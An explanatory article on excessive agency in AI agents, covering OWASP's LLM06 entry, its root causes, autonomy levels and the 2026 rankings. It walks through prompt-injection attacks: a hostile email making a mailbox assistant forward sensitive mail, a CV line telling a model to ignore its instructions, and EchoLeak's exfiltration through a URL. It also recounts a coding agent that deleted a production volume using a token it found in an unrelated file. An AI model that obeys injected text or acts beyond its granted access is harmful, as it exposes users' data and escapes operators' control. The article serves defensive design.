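# Permissions, Autonomy Levels and Excessive Agency in AI Agents

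## What a language agent can do and who allows it

A language agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for its next choice. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which only produces text for someone to read, an agent can delete a file, pay an invoice or send a letter in its user's name. The harm it can do depends partly on the quality of the model and partly on human decisions: which functions a developer connects, what the accounts behind those functions allow, and whether anyone reviews an action before it takes effect.

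Security practitioners call too much of this freedom "excessive agency". The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, includes it as *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* in its list of vulnerabilities in applications built on language models. Other researchers have tried to grade how independently an agent works, much as the car industry grades automated driving in levels.

### Once round the loop

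Suppose an assistant can read its owner's mailbox, and the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The assistant's program, ordinary code wrapped around the model, assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will process. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request and a description of the available tools. A tool is a function that can read or change something outside the model. This assistant might have two, one that lists messages and one that opens a message.

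The model then produces either an answer for the owner or a tool call. A tool call is just text in a fixed format that gives the name of a function and the values to run it with, for example "list messages" and "since midnight". The program recognises the format, runs the function, gets eleven subject lines back from the mail server, adds them to the prompt and sends it to the model again. This time the model produces a call to open the first message. The cycle continues until the model produces output with no tool call, and the program shows that output to the owner as the summary. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way, and according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, before the user hears anything.

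"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*. The model outputs a structured request, and either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation. So there is always a point between the request and the operation at which conventional software can refuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls this point the tool invocation and argues that a system should decide there whether to allow an action. The review counts reading as well as writing, so opening a message needs authority even though it changes nothing.

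### Where the limits sit

OWASP gives the example of a mailbox assistant whose developer wanted it to summarize email but chose a plugin that can also send messages. A stranger emails the owner, and the text of the message leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds to the stranger's address. OWASP names three changes that would each have prevented this, each to a different part of the system.

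The developer can limit the assistant's tools. If the plugin can only read mail, a request to send a message names a function that does not exist, and the program has nothing to run. The developer can also limit the assistant's credentials. Mail services commonly support OAuth, a standard that lets an account holder give an application access for stated purposes, called scopes, without giving it a password. With a read-only scope, the mail service will reject a request to send mail even if the plugin contains a send function. Finally, the developer can require human approval, so that the assistant only drafts messages and the owner reviews each one and presses "send".

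These three safeguards are not equally reliable. A read-only plugin protects the owner until a developer replaces it with one that can do more, or forgets to remove an old one after a trial, which OWASP mentions as a common lapse. The mail service enforces the scope on its own machines, where neither the model's output nor a bug in the plugin can change it. The protection from requiring the owner's click depends on how carefully the owner checks what they are approving. None of the three stops a hostile message from distorting the summary, and an owner who believes a false summary may do the damage by hand.

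Where a developer puts a human check matters as much as having one. A developer can write "ask before sending" into the prompt, but the check then depends on the output of the model it is supposed to control. The developer can instead build the check into the send function or the mail system, so that no email is sent until a person approves it, whatever the model produces. OWASP recommends this second approach. It also recommends that the systems behind the tools, not the model, decide which actions are allowed.

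Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties that have a say in an agent's actions in layers. At the top is the human user, on whose authority the agent acts. Below the user are the operator (the organisation that configures the agent and supplies its credentials), the main agent, any further agents to which it delegates parts of the work, and the services that carry out the operations. The layers can conflict. A user may ask for something that the operator forbids, and an operator may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. A valid credential is therefore not enough, because it identifies the program making the call but does not establish whether the right person delegated this action, on this object, for this task.

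### Four things that vary separately

Ordinary talk about "powerful" agents runs together four properties that different people control.

| Property | In the mailbox assistant | Who mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: how well the agent can perform tasks, allowed or not | How reliably it finds the messages that matter | The model's maker, and the developer who builds around the model |
| Functionality: the operations that its tools offer | List, open, perhaps send and delete | The developer who picks the tools |
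| Permission: what the systems behind the tools let the agent's identity do | Read-only or full access to the account | The account holder and the mail service, within what the developer requests |
| Autonomy: how far its design lets it act without human involvement | Whether a draft goes out without a click | The developer, sometimes through a setting left to the user |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues for treating autonomy separately from functionality. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. The user may itself be another AI agent. The paper's example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. This agent has very little functionality but a great deal of autonomy, because it runs all day in the background of an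 application and works through large volumes of sums with nobody watching. The paper contrasts it with an agent that has many tools but requests its user's feedback. If that second agent had a browser, a file system and a payment account but had to stop for approval before every step, it would have wide functionality and low autonomy.

The calculator agent can produce ten thousand wrong results before anyone notices, but it cannot act on them, though another program that uses them unchecked might. The many-tool agent can do serious harm in one action, but only if its user approves the action, whether after thought or out of habit.

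An agent's capability does not determine its autonomy either. A model with excellent benchmark scores can be used in an agent that must consult its user each time, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined chore. Feng and colleagues illustrate this by keeping one agent's model, tools and computer fixed and changing only the user's role, in five levels from operator to observer. They argue that developers have a choice, though they grant that capability may influence autonomy in practice. It surely does, since few people will approve every step of an agent that is nearly always right.

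### Two meanings of "agency"

OWASP uses "agency" broadly. Its entry first describes agency as the ability to call functions and work with other systems, but then lists excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy as causes of excessive agency. Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, using "intention" loosely enough to include machines, and they treat autonomy as separate. By their definitions, the calculator agent has low agency and high autonomy.

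Suppose a developer adds an approval step to the mailbox assistant and changes nothing else. The assistant now has less agency in OWASP's sense. In Feng and colleagues' sense, it has less autonomy but the same agency, since it can still send mail. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agency along four dimensions, which are autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Like OWASP, they treat autonomy as part of agency, but they do not include permissions as a dimension. A statement that an agent "has too much agency" is therefore hard to check until the speaker says which of these properties is too large.

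### Three older ideas

Most advice on limiting agents comes from work in the 1970s and 1980s on computers that many people used at once. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for these machines, two of which recur throughout the literature on agents.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it is that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the rule is useful even when nobody is attacking. It also leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unintended ways, and fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse. An airline example from the same paper shows that two people who use the same records may be allowed different operations on them. A reservation clerk may make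 and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, so the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by remembering the result of a check, because the system must update every remembered result when someone's authority changes. With an agent that runs for hours, for example, the owner of the mailbox might withdraw the assistant's access at noon, but a program that relies on a check from nine o'clock would go on reading. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents and call for a decision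 at each tool invocation instead of a broad credential issued at the start.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that these principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. If a design breaks one, they recommended reviewing it carefully, and the review may find that the violation does not matter.

The third idea comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the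 write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no authority over the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that authority to carry out the user's request. In Hardy's words the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to indicate on whose behalf it was opening a given file. Hardy finds the obvious fixes inadequate. Checking for the name of the billing file would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the "capability", an older sense of the word unrelated to skill. It means an unforgeable ticket that both identifies one object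 and authorises its holder to use it. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to it.

### Instructions in the mail

A mailbox assistant is a deputy of this kind. It acts with its owner's authority, and it has an extra weakness because it reads text from anyone who knows the owner's address. This exposes it to prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes as David C, gives the example of a recruiter's system that passes applicants' CVs to a model for scoring. One applicant hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve him. This is indirect prompt injection, because the applicant never touches the system directly.

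David C's title draws a comparison with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending queries (in the database language SQL) in a way that never lets the database treat the user's entry as a command. He argues that language models may never have an equivalent defense. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the developer's instructions from a stranger's letter. Training and special markings can make an attack less likely to work. Filters for known phrases are weaker because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and tells designers to plan as if an attacker had direct access to every tool the agent can call.

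He also passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Read strictly, the rule would stop an assistant that had opened a stranger's message from opening the owner's other mail, because the stranger has no right to read it. David C draws the milder conclusion that a model reading mail from outsiders should have no access to privileged tools. Even this restriction rules out much of what people want from a mail assistant, including replies sent without review.

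We know more about how attackers could succeed than about how often they do outside laboratories. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that OWASP still ranked prompt injection first on its list of LLM risks, although few cases had been recorded. There is also a case for limits when no attacker is involved. OWASP lists badly worded requests and poorly performing models among the triggers, and a model that misreads an innocent message can call the same delete function as one that an attacker has manipulated.

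The principle of least privilege limits an agent to the powers its job requires. If the job is "summarise the morning's mail", a developer can work out which tools and scope the agent needs. This is harder for "keep my correspondence in order", which might include deleting newsletters or declining an invitation. The owner may not know whether it does until the agent acts. It is therefore unclear how much functionality, permission and autonomy is too much for such a task. Because the three can vary separately, it is also unclear whether anyone can grade them on a scale that would let a buyer or regulator compare agents.

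## Excessive agency and its three root causes

OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs from an LLM", regardless of what caused the model to malfunction. By this definition, the vulnerability belongs to the application around the large language model (LLM). A mailbox assistant with a send function it doesn't need is vulnerable even if its model never produces a bad output.

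A model can produce a bad output without any attacker. OWASP's example is hallucination, where the model produces something plausible but false. The other trigger is prompt injection, where the hostile text can come from a malicious user, a tool the agent called earlier, or another agent it works with. For example, someone who has tampered with a currency converter could make it return the exchange rate followed by an instruction to email out the customer list. The program adds both to the prompt, as it does with any tool result. Another agent could pass on hostile text in the same way, perhaps after picking it up from a web page. The severity of the outcome depends on what the agent connects to. Data may leak, change or become unavailable.

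That text is from the 2025 edition. In the new edition, published in August 2026, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, but the substance of the entry seems to have stayed the same. Infosecurity Magazine gives the same definition and three causes for the new edition. The security-testing firm Citadelo compared the two editions in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and reported that the recommended measures changed little, although the whole document grew from 46 pages to 122. OWASP (2026) announced the new edition with a statement from Steve Wilson, the list's founder, who called for "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and for enforceable controls on what a system can access, decide and do.

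Respan (2026), which sells testing tools for agents, reports that OWASP's list now covers models as one component of an application. A separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers models that call tools, keep memory between sessions and have effects elsewhere. Many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists, and OWASP advises reading both.

### How the causes combine

OWASP usually traces excessive agency to at least one of three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. Excessive functionality means that the agent's tools can do things the job does not need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents from a repository might pick an outside company's tool that can also modify and delete them. A plugin might also be tried out and forgotten, but remain available to the agent. Or a plugin meant to run one particular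 shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) might fail to block others.

Excessive permissions are permissions that a tool has on the systems behind it but does not need. For example, a tool meant only to read a database might log in with an identity that can also update, insert and delete records. A tool meant to fetch the current user's documents might log in with a privileged account that can open every user's files. The second case is the same problem as in Hardy's compiler story, because the tool acts with authority that the person asking does not have.

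OWASP's only example of excessive autonomy is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm. The fault is that the application "fails to independently verify and approve high-impact actions".

A bad output does damage only when three conditions hold for the same action: a tool offers it, the system behind the tool allows the agent's identity to perform it, and nobody has to approve it. If a database tool has a delete function but a read-only login, the model's call to delete a record returns an error. If the tool has only a read function but its login can delete, the model still can't delete records unless someone adds another tool that uses the same login or finds a bug in the existing one. Because all three conditions are necessary, OWASP can offer three separate fixes for the mailbox attack, and an application can have one of the faults for years without anyone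 noticing.

Excessive functionality and excessive permissions are easy to confuse. Coralogix's *Excessive Agency in LLMs*, a guide from a monitoring company, uses the same example for both, the database-reading tool whose login also allows writing. If a tool accepts any query in SQL, the database language, the login alone determines what the tool can do, so the two causes are the same. They are distinct only for tools with a fixed list of operations.

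### The mailbox attack, one cause at a time

In the mailbox attack, the stranger's instructions enter the prompt when the assistant opens the message. The model outputs a search for a term such as "bank" or "password", and the program returns the matching messages. The model then outputs a call to send their contents to the stranger, and the mail service accepts it because the assistant's credential allows sending. The mail is sent in the owner's name, and the owner may still receive a good summary.

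All three of OWASP's fixes (a read-only plugin, a read-only credential and the owner's approval of each draft) limit the assistant's ability to send mail. None prevents it from searching the mailbox, because it has to read mail to summarise it. The owner's private messages can therefore still end up in the same prompt as the stranger's text.

If the developer changes only the plugin, the credential still allows sending email. If the developer later adds a calendar plugin that emails invitations with the same credential, the stranger again has a way to send data out, and so does anyone who steals the credential.

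A read-only credential would block the calendar plugin too. Data could still leave through any tool that does not depend on that credential, such as a browser or a messaging tool with its own login.

Citadelo instead says the permissions fault in this example is that the tool can send mail as any user, and its fix is to run the tool with the requesting user's own rights. That would confine the attack to one mailbox but would not stop it, because the owner is allowed to send mail from that mailbox. Acting with the user's rights and acting with the least access the task needs are separate requirements, and OWASP asks for both.

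Of the three cures, only approval lets the assistant help with replies. The read-only plugin and the read-only credential work for an assistant that only summarises mail, but one that answers mail must be able to send it. How well approval protects the owner depends on how carefully they read the drafts.

### The eight preventive measures

OWASP recommends eight measures in all. It does not sort them by cause, but most of them clearly belong to one.

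| Measure | OWASP's illustration | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the agent as few tools as possible | No tool for fetching web addresses if the agent does not need one | Functionality |
| Keep each tool's functions to a minimum | A mail reader that cannot send or delete | Functionality |
| Avoid open-ended tools where possible | A tool that only writes files, in place of a shell | Functionality |
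| Keep the tools' permissions to a minimum | Read access to the products table alone, for an agent that recommends purchases | Permissions |
| Run tools with the user's own rights | The user logs in, with the minimum scope, before a tool reads their code | Permissions |
| Require a person to approve high-impact actions | An approval step inside the function that posts to social media | Autonomy |
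| Check every request in the system behind the tool | None; the rule is that security policy decides, and the model does not | Permissions |
| Clean inputs and outputs | None; OWASP points to its general standard for secure code | None directly |

Checking every request enforces existing permissions without reducing them. Coralogix gives the example of a customer service agent that issues refunds. If the refund limit appears only in the agent's prompt, an injected instruction can lead the model to exceed it. A payment system that rejects refunds over the limit will do so whatever the model outputs. According to Respan, the 2026 edition goes further and recommends that developers keep credentials and the power to change data in trusted code, and send privileged calls through a policy engine, a program with fixed rules that checks each call again just before it runs.

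Cleaning the inputs doesn't fit well into the scheme of three root causes. It can make a hostile message less likely to affect the model, but OWASP's definition applies regardless of why the model malfunctions, and an application that filters its mail well can still do damage when the model makes an ordinary mistake. Cleaning the outputs fits better because it can narrow what a tool does, for example by rejecting every shell command except the permitted one.

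OWASP's 2025 text lists logging and rate limits separately, as options that "will not prevent Excessive Agency" but can limit the damage. With either in place, a bad output can still cause a damaging action. A log records an email after it has been sent. Coralogix, which sells monitoring, concedes that "a traced agent with DELETE rights still executes those deletions". A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given period, which gives whoever watches the log more time to step in. A limit of ten emails an hour on the mailbox assistant would not stop the stranger, who needs only one, but it would matter a great deal if the stranger wanted to send spam to thousands of people.

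OWASP's distinction is slightly oversimplified. When each action does little harm, such as a refund of a few dollars, a strict enough limit can keep the total harm negligible. A limit is almost useless when a single action can do serious harm, such as leaking a contract or deleting an archive.

### Where improper output handling begins

OWASP has a separate entry for improper output handling, which is a failure to check and clean a model's output before passing it to another component. Suppose the mailbox assistant's summary contains code from a hostile email, and the web page that displays the summary runs it. Removing the assistant's send function would not have helped, because the assistant called no tool. The page should have treated the summary as plain text. In the mailbox attack, by contrast, the output was a well-formed call to a real function with a valid address. Checking its form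 would not have stopped the attack, which was possible because the assistant had the ability to send mail.

Many cases involve both faults. The risk consultancy Kroll describes a chatbot that lets website users invite other people by email address. The chatbot passes the address to an internal interface that may also be able to assign roles and delete users, and a user could inject an instruction to do those things instead. Kroll treats insecure output handling, the category's older name, as the link between the injection and the excess power. A developer could fix the chatbot by rejecting any output that is not an email address, or by giving it access only to the invitation function. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends both kinds of defence, telling developers never to run model output automatically and to limit privileges so that a failed check does less harm.

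Even OWASP's own examples don't always fit neatly into one category. OWASP's list of excessive functionality examples includes a plugin that should run one shell command but fails to block others. A reader could just as well call this a failure to check output.

### Cases that strain the scheme

To write and repair software, a coding agent installs packages, runs tests, starts servers and reads error messages. Nobody can list in advance the commands it will need for an unfamiliar project, so it needs open-ended tools. OWASP allows for this by advising against such tools only "where possible". Citadelo says to avoid them altogether, which would rule out ordinary coding agents.

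If an agent's job needs a shell, the shell is not excessive functionality. The agent is still vulnerable under OWASP's definition, because a bad output could use the shell to do almost anything, including cause damage. OWASP's definition and its root causes therefore lead to different conclusions about this agent.

Limits then have to come from permissions and approval. A shell can do whatever the operating system lets its account do, so a developer can still restrict which files it reaches and whether it has a network connection. This is harder than it sounds. Coralogix recounts an incident at PocketOS in which a coding agent hit a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted a production storage volume at the hosting company Railway. A list of the credentials the developer meant the agent to use could easily have missed that token. In practice, an agent with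 a shell and a network connection has the permissions of every usable credential in every file it can read.

An agent that can only read can still leak data. Permissions usually separate reading from writing, which protects data from being changed but does not control where it goes. For example, an agent might be able to open private documents and fetch web pages but not write anything. To fetch a page, it sends an address to a server, and that address can contain any text. If the agent requests a page on an attacker's site with the owner's bank balance at the end of the address, the attacker receives the balance even if the page does not exist.

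EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an attack by this route. According to Coralogix, the attack hid instructions in an email as white text on a white background. Copilot processed them, collected sensitive data the user could access, and put it in a web address, which the software fetched automatically as it would fetch an image to display.

How such a leak is classified depends on whether the model or the display fetches the web address, though this makes no difference to the victim. If the model calls a fetching tool that the job does not need, the agent has excessive functionality, and OWASP uses a tool for fetching web addresses as an example of one to leave out. If the model only writes the address and the display fetches it, there is no tool call. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the new edition explicitly covers displays that fetch links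 automatically under improper output handling. The read-only mailbox assistant can leak data this way too. Even without a send function or permission to send, it can leak a message if the owner's screen loads images that appear in the summary.

OWASP's measures also mostly address one tool at a time, but some dangers arise only when tools are combined. For example, a travel assistant may need to read its owner's calendar and passport details, search the web for hotels and send booking requests. Together, these functions form the "lethal trifecta" that Coralogix warns about: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If a hotel's web page contains instructions and the model follows them, it can send out the passport number in a booking request.

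Coralogix says that each of the attacks in its guide needed a capability "the task never justified". An attack on the travel assistant would need only capabilities that its task does justify. Its developer could review each tool, find nothing to remove, and still have a dangerous agent. It would make more sense to ask whether one agent needs all three functions. One agent could search the web without access to the passport and pass only a hotel's reference number and price to a second agent, which would make the booking.

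### Excessive compared with what?

Most of OWASP's examples of excess compare what an agent has with what its "intended operation" needs. The agent that recommends purchases needs to read only one table, so two developers checking separately would agree that access to anything else in the database is excessive. They might disagree about an agent told to "keep my correspondence in order", because one could see deleting old newsletters as a central part of the job and the other as a serious mistake.

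Citadelo proposes a rule that is easier to apply: an agent should never be able to do more than the person asking. Google's guidance for Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, has the same rule for actions on a user's behalf. A system that knows the user's permissions can enforce this precisely, but the rule still allows far more than most tasks need. For example, an agent working for the owner of a mailbox could delete every message in it.

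A developer could instead record which permissions the agent uses over a few weeks and remove the rest. This gives a measure of excess, but it can mislead. It would treat a function the agent needs only occasionally, such as restoring a backup, as excess and keep any function the agent used for no good reason.

Security practitioners disagree about how far to pursue such limits. When ReversingLabs, a software-security company, gathered opinions on the 2026 list, Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, was sceptical of the category's high rank. "The cure for excessive agency is more agency," he said, so long as it is directed at the right thing. In his view, a system can repair its own security gaps only if it has the power to do so, and cutting that power makes it less secure as well as less capable. He also argued that reviewers can approve ordinary software because it is fixed, but an agent's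 behaviour arises each time it runs, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather put the effort into noticing failures quickly, tracing their causes and letting the system adapt.

Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and authorisation software, took the opposite view in the same article. He argued that nobody can guarantee a model will resist manipulation, but that permissions can follow fixed rules even when the model's output does not. He would give the agent a credential that grants access only to what the agent needs, expires quickly and is easy to revoke.

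Neither Hayes nor Maccherone supplied any data, but Hayes has the stronger argument about prediction. A read-only credential blocks every email the assistant might try to send, so a developer can limit its behaviour without foreseeing it. Maccherone's approach also needs a failure to learn from, which is tolerable when a service crashes and recovers, but much less so when a stranger has received the contract. However, somebody has to know what the agent needs before they can restrict its credential to "only what it strictly needs", and Hayes doesn't explain how to work that out.

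Even when a goal is vague, some permissions are easy to decide. Nearly every reading of "keep my correspondence in order" includes opening mail, and hardly any includes changing the account's password, so the developer can safely rule that out. Actions such as deleting a message or declining an invitation are harder because they may be right for one email and wrong for the next, so the developer can't settle them by granting or withholding a permission as a whole.

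### Is autonomy a separate cause?

For such actions, the developer can have the assistant ask for approval at the time, and OWASP would count a failure to ask before a high-impact action as excessive autonomy. OWASP mostly explains excessive functionality and permissions by what the job does not need, but it explains excessive autonomy by a missing check. Android Developers locates the core problem in actions whose scope is "too broad and poorly controlled" and includes human approval as one of the mitigations. On that view, the power to delete causes the problem, and the lack of a confirmation step is a missing safeguard.

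Feng and colleagues' calculator agent partly supports this view, since it can't damage anything by itself however long it runs unattended. Autonomy alone is not enough to cause damage, but neither is a delete function without a login that allows deletion.

A better test is an agent whose job is the dangerous action. Suppose a firm wants an agent to delete documents once the legal retention period has passed. The agent needs a delete function and permission to delete. If the model misreads a date and the agent deletes a contract that is still in force, no tool was superfluous, and the lack of a confirmation step looks like the cause.

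Autonomy is best regarded as a cause in its own right for actions that the job needs and no fixed rule can vet. If a program can check the relevant condition, the problem can be treated as a permission that was too coarse. The storage system could refuse to delete any document with a recent date on record, just as a payment system can refuse large refunds. But a person has to check when the date appears only in the wording of a scanned letter, or when the question is whether a client would mind. If the job does not need a power at all, removing it is better than requiring approval to use it.

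Some jobs need autonomy too. An agent that works overnight would sit idle until morning if every high-impact action needed a person's approval. OWASP's later principle of least agency, which allows only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task needs, at least applies the same standard to all three causes.

It also helps if the developer removes the tools and permissions the job clearly does not need before adding approval requests. If the mailbox assistant keeps them all and asks before each use, its owner has to answer requests for things the assistant should never have been able to attempt. With them gone, the remaining requests are about real choices, such as whether to accept Thursday's invitation.

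## How the category is ranked, and which incidents it fits

Excessive agency has risen with each edition of OWASP's list, from eighth in 2023 to sixth in the 2025 edition and third in August 2026. Agents became more common and more powerful over those years, but the rise also reflects changes in the list and in how OWASP compiles it.

### Eighth, sixth, third

The 2023 entry, *LLM08*, has nearly the same definition as the 2025 one and the same three root causes, but the advice changed more. In 2023 OWASP told developers to have a person approve all of an agent's actions before they took effect. By the 2025 edition it asked for approval only before high-impact actions. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a turn could hardly have met the older standard. The mailbox example is also more serious in the later version, where the hostile email makes the assistant search for sensitive information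 and forward it, rather than only send spam.

*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a blogger's reading of OWASP's documents, dates the 2025 edition to 18 November 2024. Excessive agency moved up two places in that edition, partly because OWASP dropped the separate entry on insecure plugin design, which had ranked just above it. The only risk it overtook that stayed on the list was denial of service, which OWASP recast as "unbounded consumption" and moved down to tenth.

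The jump to third is more substantial, because excessive agency passed three risks that are still on the list: supply chain, data and model poisoning, and improper output handling. Unbounded consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth, although Invicti calls excessive agency's climb the biggest of the year.

Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that the rise reflects how organisations now use AI. When OWASP compiled its first list, most applications were chat interfaces or tools that performed a single step. By 2026, agents that had lasting memory, could access files and carried out multi-step tasks had become normal. This is a good reason to expect agents to cause more damage in total, but it doesn't mean that any one agent is more dangerous than before.

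### A vote, checked against incidents

Earlier editions of OWASP's list relied on the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. For 2026, the team also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to process the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about 14%, were excluded.

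The final order gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) and Invicti, which both quote the 2026 document, give the same weights. OWASP's press release mentions only "thousands" of incidents and no weights. The project leads kept the incident share low because they regard the list as a consensus product that one noisy year of data should not overturn. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the incident data differed widely.

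The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incident count. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but would have missed the top ten by incident count alone.

The vote and the incident record roughly agreed on excessive agency. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity backs the project, said in OWASP's release that they agree most clearly on this risk. Invicti says the same, but also calls sensitive information disclosure the only entry on which the two fully agree. If the vote alone would have put excessive agency at or near third place, the new incident data confirmed its rise but did little to cause it.

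An outsider can't reproduce the order from the weights alone. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incident record, so a weighted average of its two ranks would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. If sensitive information disclosure came second in both, as Invicti's account suggests, it would score 2 and take first place, but it actually came second. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, perhaps scores that preserved the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote. The weights also don't show how close excessive agency came to second or fourth.

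### What a count of incidents can miss

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that teams defend against the attack so heavily that few clean successes reach a public database. This may be true, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried, and the incident record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The low count could also come from how the classifiers labeled the incidents. When a hostile email makes an assistant leak a contract, the incident involves prompt injection, excessive agency and the disclosure of sensitive information. If each record got only one label, the classifiers may have labeled many prompt injections by their results.

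OWASP accepts the high count for misinformation but explains away the low one for prompt injection. That is defensible, because companies have more reason to hide incidents than to invent them, so a high count is better evidence than a low one. But some failures are much easier to see than others. A customer who gets a false answer from a chatbot can publish it, while a company whose agent deletes a folder can restore the backup and tell nobody.

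Vulnerability databases probably also undercount excessive agency because they mostly list flaws in products, which a supplier can fix for all its customers. If a firm gives its own mail agent a credential with too much access, there may be no flawed product to list.

New reporting laws may not fill this gap. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes Europe's newest reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026, as "aimed elsewhere". The duty comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the makers of digital products, so a firm that only misconfigured its own agent is not the obvious target.

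The incident record also doesn't include the number of agents running. If ten times as many agents were running in 2026 as in 2024, and they caused five times as many incidents, the average agent would have caused half as many incidents even though the total rose.

Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the incident data reflects what has caused harm. The two agree on excessive agency, which is evidence that the problem is no longer just theoretical. Wilson says all the risks were theoretical when the first list came out. The agreement can't be used to estimate the probability that a particular agent will fail. The reported figures also don't divide the cases among functionality, permissions and autonomy, so a developer can't use them to decide which to cut first.

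Rank is also a poor guide to priorities because the risks play different roles. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system in the outer ring, amplifiers in the middle ring and harms at the centre. Excessive agency is mainly an amplifier, because it can let a successful injection cause a dangerous action instead of just a wrong answer. It can also be a way in, for example when an attacker has compromised a tool that the agent calls.

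The mailbox attack depends on both prompt injection and excessive agency, so removing either would stop it. Nobody knows how to remove prompt injection reliably, which is a better reason to work on excessive agency than its third-place ranking. This work also helps with other risks. Eric reviewed the recommended measures for all ten entries and found that, for six of them, the measures are based on least privilege, authorisation in the systems behind the model, or checks where the model's output is used.

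### A separate list for agents

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Help Net Security quotes the leads of OWASP's older list, who write that the risk moves to the agentic list "the moment that model becomes an actor". OWASP has kept excessive agency on the older list, where it ranks third, and added cross-references to the agentic list. Read literally, the leads' statement would remove the entry from the older list, because the entry is about a model's ability to call tools.

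The principle of least agency comes from the agentic list. It extends least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, to also limit how much the agent does without human involvement.

Suppose a firm wants to file incoming invoices by supplier. Under least privilege, a developer would give an agent access only to the invoice folder. Under least agency, the developer would also consider whether the job needs an agent at all. If most invoices show the supplier's name in a fixed place, ordinary code can file them, and a model can suggest a folder for the rest. Least agency is harder to apply to a request like "keep my correspondence in order", because the owner hasn't set any bounds.

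Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* describes OWASP's maturity model of June 2026, which gives companies a more practical test. The model places each use of AI on two scales. The first has six types of deployment, from tools that staff adopt without approval to agents that the company builds itself. The second has four levels of governance, from no policy for agents to continuous monitoring with rules enforced by software. If governance lags behind deployment, the company can invest in controls designed for agents or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough.

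By this test, the acceptable amount of agency depends on the company as well as the task. If two firms give the same agent the same job, but only one can monitor and stop it at night, only that firm should let it run overnight. This makes the test easier to use than least agency, because a firm usually knows more about its own monitoring than about everything a vague task might require.

### How the agentic list divides the old category

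Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, write that the project had already covered excessive agency but needed to go deeper into the security of agents. Three of the new entries cover much of the same ground:

- **Tool misuse (ASI02):** an agent puts a legitimate tool to destructive use.
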